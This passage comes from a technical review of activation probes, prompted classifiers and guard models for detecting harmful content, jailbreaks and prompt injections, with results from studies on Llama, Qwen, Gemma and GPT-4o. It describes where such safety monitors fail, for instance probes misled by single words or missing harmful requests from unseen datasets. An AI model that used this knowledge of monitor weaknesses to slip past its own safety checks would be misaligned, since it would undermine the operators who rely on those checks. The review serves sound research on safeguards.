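| Non-linear network | 85.4% | 83.9% | 87.2% | 84.0% |

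The network scores higher on two models and lower on two, and every difference is less than one point. Every classifier was trained on WildGuardMix, so seven of the eight benchmarks come from other sources, and a flexible classifier's advantage could shrink on those.

### Choosing the layer

Early layers mostly represent words and grammar, and the last layers prepare the prediction of the next token. An engineer can't know in advance in which layer harmful and harmless texts will differ most clearly. Engineers usually train one probe per layer and keep the one that does best on a validation set, a group of labelled texts separate from both the training and the test data. Choosing the layer on the test data would inflate the score, because the best of, say, 30 probes leads partly by luck.

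Wehner and Fritz chose layer 20 in this way. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that probes on Qwen3-4B did best in the middle layers and worse at the end. But Chrabąszcz and colleagues found no layer that was best for every model and dataset. When they trained a classifier to weight the layers, it gave more weight to the middle layers in Mistral and the last ones in OLMo 2. Khatri and colleagues used only the final layer, which may have reduced their accuracy somewhat on Llama.

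Training a probe on several layers avoids having to choose one. In the tests by Chrabąszcz and colleagues, this raised the average F1 by 0.6 to 3.4 points over the last layer alone. A small subset of the layers did better than one layer or all of them, which suggests that neighbouring layers carry much the same information.

Meyoyan and Del Corro examined how one of their probes had learned to weight the 28 layers of Llama-3.2-3B. For toxic prompts that it classified correctly, the probe spread the weight over layers 17 to 28. For harmless prompts, it concentrated the weight on the last two layers, with a little on the vectors that enter the first layer. The weights for toxic prompts that it missed resembled those for harmless prompts. These weights describe how the probe combined the layers, but a probe restricted to a single layer might have done nearly as well.

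### Results with fixed and learned pooling

Meyoyan and Del Corro compared three kinds of pooling, with both training and test prompts taken from ToxicChat. All three pool first over the tokens within each layer and then over all the layers. Fixed pooling takes a mean or a maximum at each step. The attention gate is the attention-weighted mean described above. Self-attention, the most elaborate kind, compares the vectors with one another before pooling them. A linear classifier then makes the decision in every case.

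| Pooling | Added parameters | ToxicChat, Llama-3.2-3B | ToxicChat, GPT-OSS-20B | ToxicChat, Qwen3-30B | WildGuardMix, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed | about 3,000 | 73.5% | 77.4% | 73.2% | 82.8% |
| Attention gate | about 100,000 | 80.5% | 79.2% | 80.9% | 86.0% |
| Self-attention | 26 to 35 million | 84.5% | 86.2% | 83.8% | 88.6% |

The figures are F1 scores, and the parameter counts are for the probes alone. The probes rank in the same order in every column. Repeated runs differed by about one point or less, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between fixed pooling and self-attention, which is 9 to 11 points on ToxicChat. The larger models, GPT-OSS and this version of Qwen3, did not do clearly better than the 3-billion-parameter Llama, but they activate only part of their network at a time, so all three models use about 3 billion parameters per token.

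The gap between fixed pooling and the attention gate shows how much it can help to learn which tokens and layers matter. The self-attention probe has many more parameters, but its lead doesn't seem to come from its size. When Meyoyan and Del Corro varied it from 18 million to 283 million parameters, its F1 on ToxicChat stayed between 82.8% and 84.5%, and the largest version was not the best. The smaller probes were more sensitive to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. A poor choice could ruin the fixed-pooling probe and the attention gate, while self-attention did reasonably well with most settings. Meyoyan and Del Corro tried about 100 settings per dataset and used validation data to choose among them.

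They didn't test the last token on its own, but Chrabąszcz and colleagues did, and found that it beat the mean over tokens by 1.7 to 3.3 points on all four of their models. A plain average includes many vectors from positions where the model had read only part of the text. The two sets of results are compatible, since both the last token and a learned weighting improve on the mean.

*Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet and colleagues, 2024) introduced MULI, an older method that falls between prompting and probing. MULI gives the text to a chatbot and trains a small classifier on the logits for the first token of the reply, using the whole vocabulary instead of only "Yes" and "No". A chatbot about to refuse assigns higher logits to words that begin a refusal, and the classifier can detect this without any question in the prompt.

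MULI is also close to a linear probe. A model computes each logit as a weighted sum of the final activations, so a weighted sum of logits is also a weighted sum of those activations, apart from any rescaling in between. Meyoyan and Del Corro list MULI's F1 as 77.8% on ToxicChat and 83.8% on WildGuardMix. On both datasets, MULI scores higher than their fixed pooling on Llama-3.2-3B and lower than both kinds of learned pooling, which can use other layers and tokens.

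### Latent prototypes and SIREN

At each layer, Chrabąszcz and colleagues average the last-token activations of the harmful training texts, and separately those of the harmless ones. These two averages are called prototypes, and the classifier assigns a new text to the class whose prototype is nearer.

Ordinary distance works badly here because some numbers in an activation vary widely for reasons unrelated to harm. A difference of 2 means little in a number that ranges over 50 from text to text, but a lot in one that hardly ever moves by more than 0.1. The method therefore uses the Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how much the numbers vary and how they vary together:

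d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here μ is a prototype and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of these variations. On the last layer alone, switching from ordinary to Mahalanobis distance raised the average F1 by 5.8 to 10.4 points.

Each layer's classifier is linear because both prototypes share the same Σ. Subtracting one squared distance from the other cancels the terms with h squared and leaves a weighted sum of the entries of h, with weights w = Σ⁻¹(μ_harmful − μ_harmless), plus a constant. The prototype method is therefore another way to find a linear probe's weights, without adjusting them gradually. A last step combines the layers' results and drops the layers that add little.

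The prototypes reached an F1 of 88.0% on held-out WildGuardMix prompts with Llama-3.1-8B, 87.6% with Mistral-7B, 88.5% with OLMo-2-7B and 86.2% with Qwen3-8B. These scores are similar to the 88.6% that Meyoyan and Del Corro reached with self-attention on a smaller model, but the prototypes need far less training.

SIREN, the method of Jiao and colleagues, uses linear probes to select the input for a non-linear network. It averages the activations over all tokens and trains a linear probe at every layer, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero. From each layer, it keeps the numbers with the largest weights, taking enough of them to account for a set share of the total weight size, usually 60% to 90%. It multiplies these numbers by a factor based on how well the layer's probe did on validation data, from 0 for the worst layer to 1 for the best. Finally, it joins the numbers from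 all layers into one vector and trains the non-linear network on it.

Few of the numbers are necessary. On Llama-3.2-1B, SIREN's average score was 84.0% with 571 of the roughly 32,700 numbers, 85.8% with 4,214, and 85.7% with all of them.

Jiao and colleagues trained SIREN on a combined set of about 237,000 examples from seven safety datasets and tested it on held-out texts from the same datasets. They compared it with guard models that Meta and Alibaba had built from the same four language models. The table gives the average macro F1 over the seven datasets, which can't be compared directly with the F1 scores above.

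| Language model | SIREN | Guard model built from it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 85.6% | 81.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 85.7% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3% | 77.0% |

On Qwen3-4B, the best linear probe on a single layer reached about 79%, 8 points below SIREN and 4 below the guard model. SIREN uses both more layers and a non-linear network, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

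### Probes and guard models with different training data

Most published comparisons between probes and guard models give the probe an advantage. Researchers train the probe on one part of a benchmark and test it on another part labelled by the same annotators. They run the guard models as released or copy their scores from earlier papers, and many of these models were trained on other data with different definitions of harmful content.

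ToxicChat shows how large this advantage can be. Meyoyan and Del Corro list an F1 of 61.6% on it for Llama Guard, Meta's first guard model, and 61.4% for OpenAI's moderation tool. Fixed pooling on Llama-3.2-3B scored 73.5% when trained on ToxicChat, but only 53.3%, below both of those tools, when trained on WildGuardMix. The same change in training data lowered the attention gate from 80.5% to 64.8% and self-attention from 84.5% to 72.9%. These two probes still outperformed both tools, but by a much smaller margin. Meyoyan and Del Corro say that comparisons across datasets like this one are not controlled.

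The latent prototypes also do worse on ToxicChat when they are trained on a different dataset. On Llama-3.1-8B, their F1 on ToxicChat was 83.7% after training on ToxicChat and 69.2% after training on WildGuardMix. The higher score beats all five guard models in the main comparison by Chrabąszcz and colleagues, while the lower one is behind three of them, including WildGuard at 70.1%. On the other three language models, training on WildGuardMix instead of ToxicChat lowered F1 by 7 to 14 points.

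It is fairer to compare the probe with a separate classifier trained on the same dataset, and three of the benchmarks have such a classifier. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned ToxicChat-T5 on ToxicChat, the WildGuardMix team trained WildGuard on WildGuardMix, and Ji and colleagues trained the guard model BeaverDam on BeaverTails. The first two rows below use the probes of Meyoyan and Del Corro on Llama-3.2-3B, and the last row uses the six-layer network of Khatri and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B.

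| Benchmark | Separate classifier | Its F1 | Fixed-pooling probe | Most elaborate probe |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ToxicChat | ToxicChat-T5 | 82.2% | 73.5% | 84.5% |
| WildGuardMix | WildGuard | 88.9% | 82.8% | 88.6% |
| BeaverTails | BeaverDam | 89.9% | not tested | 82.7% |

When the training data comes from the same source, fixed-pooling probes trail the separate classifiers by 6 to 9 points. Self-attention probes roughly match the classifiers on two benchmarks. In tests by Chrabąszcz and colleagues, the latent prototypes on Llama-3.1-8B also match WildGuard on WildGuardMix, with both scoring 88.0%. On BeaverTails, the six-layer network is 7 points behind.

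Even these comparisons are imperfect, because F1 depends on the share of test prompts that are toxic, and a copied score may come from a test set with a different share. Meyoyan and Del Corro tested only on the ToxicChat prompts that people had labelled, which leaves out prompts marked harmless automatically. They report an accuracy of 96.1% and an F1 of 84.5% for self-attention, which imply that between 11% and 14% of their test prompts were toxic, compared with 7.1% in the whole dataset.

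Khatri and colleagues also copy the scores of other classifiers. On BeaverTails they list 84.4% for WildGuard and 86.1% for GPT-4, both slightly above their probe's 82.7%, which combines a precision of 84.1% with a recall of 81.4%. Unlike the probe, WildGuard and GPT-4 were not trained on BeaverTails labels. Llama Guard 2 scores only 71.8%, about the same as a classifier that flags everything. It is also unclear whether the probe received the answers as input. The labels apply to a question and its answer together, but Khatri and colleagues describe passing only prompts through the model. If the probe had no access to the answers, its score would be surprisingly high, and the other classifiers would have had a different task.

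On Aegis 2.0, the same design had an F1 of 83.5%, compared with 81.9% for WildGuard and 77.3% for Llama Guard 3, neither of which was trained on that dataset. It reached 99.1% on WildJailbreak, a dataset of prompts written by language models, but Khatri and colleagues left out the disguised requests and used only the direct ones. Because the same design's F1 ranged from 83% to 99% across datasets, a probe's F1 is hard to interpret without knowing which dataset was used.

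The comparison between SIREN and guard models has the same weakness. Jiao and colleagues trained SIREN on data from all seven benchmarks but ran the guard models as released. For both Qwen3 models, SIREN's largest lead was 13 to 15 points, on OpenAI's moderation dataset. Chrabąszcz and colleagues count 1,680 prompts in that dataset and don't list it among those with a public training split. SIREN's training data include 1,344 examples from it, exactly four-fifths of the total, so SIREN was apparently trained on most of a dataset that other developers use only for testing. Qwen3Guard beat SIREN at both sizes on ToxicChat and WildGuardMix, by 0.4 to 2.6 points.

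Jiao and colleagues also trained SIREN on the activations of the guard models themselves, and the results suggest how much the training data matter. SIREN raised the average from 77.0% for Llama Guard 3's written verdicts to 87.1%, and from 83.4% for Qwen3Guard-4B's to 87.6%. It did almost as well on the ordinary versions of the same models, with averages of 86.3% and 86.7%. Llama Guard 3's activations therefore contained enough information to match the benchmark labels far better than its verdicts did. A likely reason is that its verdicts follow Meta's own definition of harm, while SIREN had learned the benchmarks' definitions. Fine-tuning the guard models on the same seven datasets would show how much of SIREN's lead remains.

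### Labels from another classifier, and the harms that probes miss

The quality of a probe is limited by its labels, which don't always come from people. Wehner and Fritz gave Gemma-3-1B toxic comments from the Civil Comments dataset, had it write replies, and averaged the activations over the tokens of each reply. They then scored the replies with a RoBERTa classifier and labeled those scoring at least 0.5 as toxic. The probes learned to reproduce these labels. If RoBERTa wrongly labels a harmless mention of a minority as toxic, the probe is trained to do the same, and the test counts the probe's error as a correct answer.

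Wehner and Fritz wanted to use probes as a training signal to make the model less toxic, so they mostly report how well probes worked after further training. When they fine-tuned Gemma on toxic comments in the ordinary way, probes newly trained on the result had an AUROC of 0.96. New probes reached only 0.77 after training that rewarded replies with a low RoBERTa score, but 0.99 after similar training in which ten probes scored the replies. Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment once and describe the results as noisy. Still, an engineer who changes the underlying model should test the probe again and may have to retrain it.

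Chrabąszcz and colleagues also looked at which prompts in WildGuardMix their prototypes misclassified on all four language models. These failures were concentrated in a few subjects. They included 24% of the harmful prompts about stereotypes and discrimination, 19% of those about sexual content and 17% of those about fraud and other illegal activities. No prompt in the categories for hate speech and toxic language, violence, or cyberattacks was misclassified on all four models. People could reasonably disagree with the labels on some of the misclassified prompts. One prompt labelled harmful, for example, is a request for a guide, written in coded phrases, to talking with a 15-year-old about sex and consent. A probe that matched such labels perfectly would not necessarily be a better classifier.

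## Experiments that run both methods on the same data

Two studies from 2025 ran prompted classifiers and probes on the same texts and came to different conclusions. In a study at OpenAI, probes on GPT-4o beat the prompted model once they were trained on enough labelled examples. In a study of Meta's Llama 3.3, the prompted model outperformed the probe until the researchers trained the probe on labelled texts from the sources it would be tested on.

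### Harassment and violence on GPT-4o

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, used 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand for OpenAI's moderation categories. The passages include single messages, whole conversations and fragments of conversations, and some are not in English. Tillman and Mossing concentrated on harassment and violence, which had relatively many positive examples. They set aside a fifth of the passages for testing:

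| Category | Positive test passages | Negative test passages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harassment | 149 | 373 |
| Violence | 222 | 300 |

If the training passages have the same proportions, they include about 600 cases of harassment and 890 of violence.

For the zero-shot classifier, Tillman and Mossing asked GPT-4o whether the passage contained harassment (or violence) and subtracted the logit for "No" from the logit for "Yes". They compared this score with three kinds of probe, all trained with logistic regression:

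- An ordinary probe used the last token's activations after GPT-4o had read the passage without any question.
- A prompted probe used the last token's activations after GPT-4o had read the passage followed by the question.
- A third probe used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The list had about 512,000 entries, with 64 in use per token. For each entry, Tillman and Mossing took the highest value over all tokens, and they gave the probe the 1,000 entries that differed most between positive and negative passages.

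With few labels, the zero-shot score was hard to beat, but all three probes could beat it given enough training data. The prompted probe needed the fewest labels, and its lead over the ordinary probe was largest when labels were scarce. With plenty of labels, the autoencoder probe did about as well as the prompted probe without needing a question at run time, but OpenAI first had to train the autoencoder on 136 billion tokens of text.

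Tillman and Mossing plot AUROC against the number of positive training examples but don't report precision or recall, so their results don't show how many false alarms an operator would get at a given threshold. Their test sets would be too small to evaluate a strict threshold anyway, since 1% of 373 harmless passages is fewer than four. Even AUROC is uncertain at this size. A value near 0.9 on the harassment set has a margin of error of about 0.03, although differences between methods tested on the same passages are somewhat more reliable.

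The study probably underestimates zero-shot prompting. Tillman and Mossing acknowledge they put little effort into wording their prompts, and they didn't let the model reason before answering. A more careful prompt would probably improve classification under a content policy with many exceptions. They also left fine-tuning out of the comparison, though they mention that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a larger dataset, matches or slightly exceeds their best results.

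Tillman and Mossing tried a method that uses no labels. It finds the direction along which prompted activations vary most and scores each text by its position along that direction. The method never beat GPT-4o's own answer, so there was no reason to prefer activations when labels were unavailable.

### Labelled examples in the prompt

An operator with labelled passages could put them in the prompt instead of training a probe. Tillman and Mossing tried this with 1 to 32 random examples. The examples didn't help on any task, and results for harassment and violence tended to get worse as they added more.

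*From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) reports a similar failure for hate speech, where no few-shot prompt tried on its 4-billion-parameter model matched the zero-shot prompt. These results conflict with those of Ye and colleagues and of Bateni, whose models usually improved with examples. The length of the examples may explain part of the difference for GPT-4o. Bateni's were single sentences, but many of OpenAI's passages run to hundreds of tokens, so 32 of them make a very long prompt. Tillman and Mossing also chose their examples at random, while Bateni's best prompts used examples chosen for their similarity to the text being classified.

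Labels were therefore more useful for training a probe than as examples in GPT-4o's prompt. This may not hold for short texts or well-chosen examples.

### Why the added question helps a probe

A zero-shot score and a prompted probe are mathematically close. Like MULI's classifier, the zero-shot score is a weighted sum of the final activations, apart from rescaling:

score = (u_Yes − u_No) · h

where h is the last token's final activation and u_Yes and u_No are the weights the model uses for the two words. This has the same form as a linear probe. The difference is in where the weights come from. The zero-shot weights are a by-product of training the model to write text, while a prompted probe's weights are fitted to labelled examples of harm. The probe can also use an earlier layer. Tillman and Mossing got the best results about three quarters of the way through the model.

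The question also changes the activations. Without it, the last token's activation is mainly used to predict the text that comes next, and harassment may matter little for that. After a question about harassment, the model has to gather the relevant information at the last token to answer. Tillman and Mossing suggest that this is why prompted probes need fewer labels, but they didn't test it directly.

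This similarity may also explain why combining the two methods helped so little. Tillman and Mossing trained a second classifier on the prompted probe's score and the Yes-minus-No score together. It did about as well as the better of the two scores alone, so the model's answer added almost no information to what the probe already used.

Prompted probing takes more compute than ordinary probing because the model also has to process the question. The position of the question makes a large difference when an operator checks for several kinds of harm. Suppose an operator checks a 500-token conversation for ten categories of harm, with a 30-token question for each. If each question comes before the conversation, the model has to process the conversation again for every category, which takes 5,300 tokens in total. If the questions come afterwards, the model can process the conversation once and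 then each question separately, which takes 800. Tillman and Mossing found that a question placed only at the end worked almost as well as a prompt that also introduced the task at the beginning.

They also trained probes on English passages and tested them on other languages, and trained probes on single messages and tested them on conversations. For a given score on familiar data, prompted probes did at least as well as ordinary probes on the unfamiliar data in all four combinations of task and shift. The autoencoder probes did worse than ordinary ones in two of the four.

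### Prompted probing on open models

GPT-4o is a closed model, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment on it. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tested prompted probing on three open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. They used nine datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a text to take control of a chatbot. They tested each probe on a dataset not used to train it and compared the malicious texts with a shared pool of harmless ones.

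David and Fomin varied the text they added after the user's message. One version told the model to begin its reply by classifying the input as "malicious" or "benign". Another was identical except that it named the classes "A" and "B" without explaining them. The table shows averages over the nine datasets, calculated from the published results for each.

| Model | Added text | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
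|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 0.897 | 31% |
| | classes A and B | 0.934 | 22% |
| | malicious or benign | 0.936 | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | none | 0.942 | 30% |
| | classes A and B | 0.953 | 34% |
| | malicious or benign | 0.947 | 35% |
| Gemma-4-12B | none | 0.917 | 18% |
| | classes A and B | 0.944 | 35% |
| | malicious or benign | 0.949 | 42% |

The meaningless letters raised AUROC about as much as the real question did. On Llama, a request to read the message carefully had no such effect, so being told to classify seems to matter more than being told what to look for. But at 1% false positives, the real question was clearly better on Llama and Gemma. On Llama, the letters lowered recall at this threshold below the ordinary probe's, even though they raised AUROC. An operator who chose the added text by AUROC alone could easily have picked the worse one.

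David and Fomin found a likely reason for the improvement on Gemma. For each dataset, they computed the average difference between malicious and harmless activations. These differences pointed in almost unrelated directions without added text, with an average cosine similarity of 0.18, but adding a request to classify raised the similarity to 0.90. A probe trained on some datasets was then much more likely to work on another. On Llama and Qwen, a direction computed from all but one dataset already separated malicious from harmless activations well in the remaining dataset without added text. This may be why Qwen gained so little, but it doesn't explain Llama's larger gain.

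Added text also helped four kinds of probe that pool over all tokens instead of using only the last one. It raised their AUROC by an average of 0.4 to 4.5 points, depending on the model and the probe. The best wording varied by probe, and off-topic text often helped nearly as much as a question.

David and Fomin didn't score the models' own answers, so their study can't show whether a prompted probe beats asking the models directly. Both work at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, and their data concern attacks on chatbots, not toxic comments.

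### High-stakes conversations on Llama 3.3

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, looked for conversations in which a chatbot's response could have serious real-world consequences. These "high-stakes" conversations are not always harmful. One of their examples, which a harm classifier should let through, is a plea for help in gathering evidence against a chemical plant that dumps waste into the sea. The medical reports in their test data are also high-stakes but involve no wrongdoing.

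McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write about 8,000 training texts in four languages and in a range of tones and lengths. They trained probes on activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on six existing datasets, which include medical conversations, social media posts about mental health, and attempts to provoke chatbots into harmful answers. The datasets had no labels for stakes, so GPT-4o rated the stakes of each text from 1 to 10. The researchers dropped texts with middling or uncertain ratings and balanced the rest so that half were high-stakes.

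The probes had an advantage here because GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data. McKenzie and colleagues checked the labels by rating 20 texts from each dataset themselves. They agreed with GPT-4o on 87% of the texts and with one another on 78%. Agreement was lowest on Aya Redteaming, a set of multilingual prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, at 75% with GPT-4o and 58% with one another.

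The models often refused to answer on these datasets, so the researchers scored two prewritten continuations instead of a generated answer. They tried four prompts per model and chose one by its AUROC on separate development data. For comparison, they also fine-tuned four smaller Llama and Gemma models on the synthetic texts.

McKenzie and colleagues' best probes combined information from all tokens, while those that used only the last token did consistently badly. For harmful prompts, however, Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that the last token did better than the mean. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that judging the stakes often requires the context of the whole conversation. Their inputs also had no question at the end to prompt the model to gather that context in the last token.

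The largest prompted models, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, had the highest AUROC overall. The probe on Llama-3.3-70B beat prompted and fine-tuned models with 1 billion parameters and did about as well as medium-sized ones. The next table compares probes and prompts on the same language model, averaged over the six datasets.

| Language model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, prompted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.887 | 0.877 or 0.916 |
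| Gemma-3-27B | 0.913 | 0.945 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.916 | 0.929 or 0.970 |

McKenzie and colleagues give two different averages for each prompted Llama model and don't explain the difference. Prompting beats the probe on the 70B model with either average, but on the 8B model the result depends on which average is right. The Gemma average comes from the same list as the two higher Llama averages, so prompted Gemma's lead over the probe could also be smaller than it looks.

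At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations and the best language-model classifier caught 55%. Prompted Llama-3.1-8B also beat the 70B model's probes at this threshold, although it ranked below them on AUROC. These figures are rough because some of the test sets are small. The smallest has only 43 low-stakes conversations, so a single false alarm puts its false positive rate above 1%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither method is good enough to act alone where false alarms directly affect users.

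The two test sets closest to harmful content gave mixed results. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which contains conversations with harmful requests, the probe had an AUROC of about 0.95, but the prompted model was better, especially when few false alarms were allowed. On Aya Redteaming, the probes scored about 0.90 and beat every other classifier except prompted Llama-3.3-70B. This dataset also had the least reliable labels.

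Handwritten test cases showed that single words could mislead the probe. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but not when the researchers removed "emergency". It missed prompts in favor of "responsible money laundering". It also gave a request for ways to harass people a lower score when an ordinary request for a travel plan came first.

### Adding labelled texts from the target source

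McKenzie and colleagues then gave the probes some labelled texts from the four test datasets that had development data. They call these texts deployment samples because an operator could collect similar ones from a running system.

Adding 32 deployment samples, half of them high-stakes, improved the probes, and with more samples they outperformed prompted Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on synthetic texts and then on deployment samples did better than probes trained on deployment samples alone, even when 256 deployment samples were available.

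This part of the experiment favours the probes, because the researchers used the development data only to choose between four prompts for the prompted models and gave the fine-tuned models no deployment samples. The results show that a few hundred relevant labels can make a probe outperform a good zero-shot prompt, but a fine-tuned model might have gained as much or more from the same labels.

### Cost, and combining the two methods

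A probe adds little computation if the language model has to process the text anyway. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that Llama-3.3-70B performs about 140 billion arithmetic operations per token, Llama-3.1-8B about 16 billion, and their attention probe about 16,000. The probe therefore needs roughly a million times fewer operations than a separate 8B classifier and more than eight million times fewer than prompting the 70B model.

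These ratios assume that Llama-3.3-70B is producing the chatbot's replies, so getting its activations takes no extra compute. A website operator who only wants to screen comments would have to run the 70B model just to get the activations. The probe would then take about as much compute as prompting that model, and more than prompting a smaller one.

The estimate also includes the computation for the prompted 70B model to read every conversation a second time, because the prompt changes the format. McKenzie and colleagues note that asking the question at the end of the original conversation could reduce this computation, but they don't know how it would affect the results.

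They also tested a cascade, in which the probe scores every text and passes the least certain ones to a costlier classifier. The procedure has three steps:

1. The probe scores all the texts, and software ranks them.
2. The texts closest to the middle of the ranking go to a prompted or fine-tuned language model. The operator decides what percentage to send.
3. For those texts, the final score is the average of the probe's score and the language model's. The others keep the probe's score.

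With fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B as the second classifier, sending it 40% of the texts gave the same AUROC as running it alone on all of them. In general, a cascade either improved the results with the same amount of computation or matched them with a half to a third as much. The exception was prompted Llama-3.3-70B, which no cascade beat, although some came close with much less computation. Adding prompted Gemma-3-1B, a weak second classifier, made the results much worse than the probe's alone.

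Several cascades outperformed both the probe and the second classifier alone, which suggests that the two made different mistakes. *Activation Monitoring* also reports that probes and text classifiers made uncorrelated errors. Tillman and Mossing found almost no such gain, but they combined two readings of the same model after the same question. In most of the successful cascades, the probe used the 70B model and the second score came from a smaller one.

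The rule for choosing uncertain texts relies on the test data being balanced. When half of the texts are high-stakes, the middle of the ranking is a reasonable place to look for uncertain ones. If only 1% of texts are harmful, the texts in the middle are harmless and the uncertain ones are near the top. An operator would need a different rule, and McKenzie and colleagues say they wouldn't recommend theirs for a real system.

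### Why the two studies disagree

McKenzie and colleagues attribute the disagreement with Tillman and Mossing to the training data and to the effort they put into their prompts.

The match between training and test data is probably the more important of these. Tillman and Mossing trained and tested on passages from one collection, labelled by the same experts, whereas McKenzie and colleagues trained on synthetic texts and tested on existing datasets. Their probes had an AUROC above 0.99 on held-out synthetic texts, but only about 0.92 on the existing datasets. When McKenzie and colleagues added texts from those datasets to the training data, the probes outperformed the prompted model, as probes had in Tillman and Mossing's experiment at OpenAI.

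The number of labels can't explain the difference by itself. McKenzie and colleagues had about 8,000 training texts, while Tillman and Mossing had fewer than 2,100 passages. Depending on where the labels come from, a probe may need only a few hundred to overtake a prompt, or even thousands may not be enough. Neither study reliably shows how many labels an operator would need for another task.

Better prompts also gave the probes a higher score to beat. The choice among the four prompts had a large effect on AUROC, particularly for some of the smaller models. Tillman and Mossing made no comparable effort to improve their prompt, so their probes may have beaten a weaker prompt than an operator would use.

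In the Llama study, average AUROC for prompting ranged from 0.71 with the smallest model to 0.97 with the largest. A probe on a 70B model can therefore beat a prompted 1B model simply because the 70B model is more capable. Size doesn't explain why the probes did better at OpenAI, where both methods used GPT-4o.

It is unclear how much reasoning would have changed the OpenAI result. When McKenzie and colleagues let their prompted models reason before answering, Gemma-3-12B improved from 0.908 to 0.959, but Llama-3.3-70B fell from 0.970 to 0.928. Llama-3.2-1B gave an unusable answer 77% of the time.

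### Both methods on Llama-3.1-8B

The most useful comparison for toxicity would test both methods with the same open-weight model on the same toxicity dataset, and report precision and recall separately. No study from 2026 appears to have done this. Khatri and colleagues report 86% precision and 81% recall for their probe on Aegis 2.0, but they did not prompt the same model to classify those texts.

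*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) comes closest. Fomin used zero-shot prompting to have Llama-3.1-8B classify texts, and trained a linear probe on the same model's activations. The data were about 105,000 texts from several sources, some of them attacks on chatbots and the rest harmless. He tested the probe on each dataset after training it on the others. The table gives recall for three kinds of malicious text and the false-positive rate for harmless text.

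| Texts | Prompted | Probe, threshold 0.5 | Probe, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful requests | 85.8% | 69.7% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 60.0% | 71.2% | 59.5% |
| Instructions hidden in emails and other documents | 7.1% | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| Harmless texts wrongly flagged | 4.4% | 6.8% | 3.7% |

The comparison is fairest when the probe's threshold is 0.9, because the two methods then have similar false-positive rates. At that threshold, prompting caught 21 percentage points more of the harmful requests, and the two methods did equally well on jailbreaks. The probe was far better at finding hidden instructions, which can appear in text that looks like an ordinary email overall.

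Fomin doesn't report precision. If harmful requests made up 7.1% of incoming texts, which is ToxicChat's base rate, precision would be about 60% for the prompted model, 57% for the probe at 0.9 and 44% for the probe at 0.5. The probe at 0.9 would therefore have similar precision to the prompted model, but it would miss 35% of the harmful requests, compared with 14% for the prompted model.

The results for hidden instructions depended heavily on the prompt. In a separate test of four prompts, recall on these attacks ranged from 11% to 93%, while the false-positive rate rose from 1.4% to 18.9%. The best usable prompt caught 46% of the attacks with a false-positive rate of 3.5%, and the probe caught 68% at the same false-positive rate. Fomin treats each prompt as a classifier with one fixed threshold. A logit score would have let him adjust the threshold and might have narrowed the gap.

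Fomin's probe, like the one McKenzie and colleagues trained on synthetic texts, was trained without labels from the dataset it was tested on. Under these conditions, prompting detected harmful requests better than the probe did, even on a model with 8 billion parameters. Llama Guard did better than both methods, catching 97% of the harmful requests with a false positive rate of 3.0%.

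## Tests on data and models the probe was not trained on

On datasets it wasn't trained on, Fomin's probe missed more harmful requests than the same model did when prompted. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that probes learn only the phrasing and vocabulary of the harmful texts they were trained on, and don't detect harm at all.

### The case against probes

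Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one harmful dataset and one harmless dataset, with at most 500 prompts from each. Each probe was a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Its input was the last token's activation at the last layer. On held-out prompts from the same two datasets, accuracy was above 98% for every model and pair of datasets.

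They then tested the probes on datasets not used in training. The training data combined Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, with harmful questions from either BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions. The test data were harmless prompts from Dolly, another instruction dataset, and harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench. The table shows the share of each test set that the probes flagged, so a good probe would have a low figure for Dolly and high figures for the other two.

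| Language model | Dolly, BeaverTails training | HarmBench, BeaverTails training | AdvBench, BeaverTails training | Dolly, ForbiddenQuestions training | HarmBench, ForbiddenQuestions training | AdvBench, ForbiddenQuestions training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.4% | 29.5% | 34.2% | 9.4% | 7.5% | 11.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
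| Llama-3.1-70B | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.6% | 10.5% | 12.1% | 4.8% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% | 11.0% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.4% | 21.0% | 36.2% | 5.2% | 2.5% | 6.9% |

Every probe flagged less than a third of HarmBench's harmful prompts. In nine of the 14 cases, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones. Probes on larger models didn't reliably do better. When trained on BeaverTails, the probe on Llama-3.1-70B flagged less than half as many HarmBench prompts as the probe on the 8B model.

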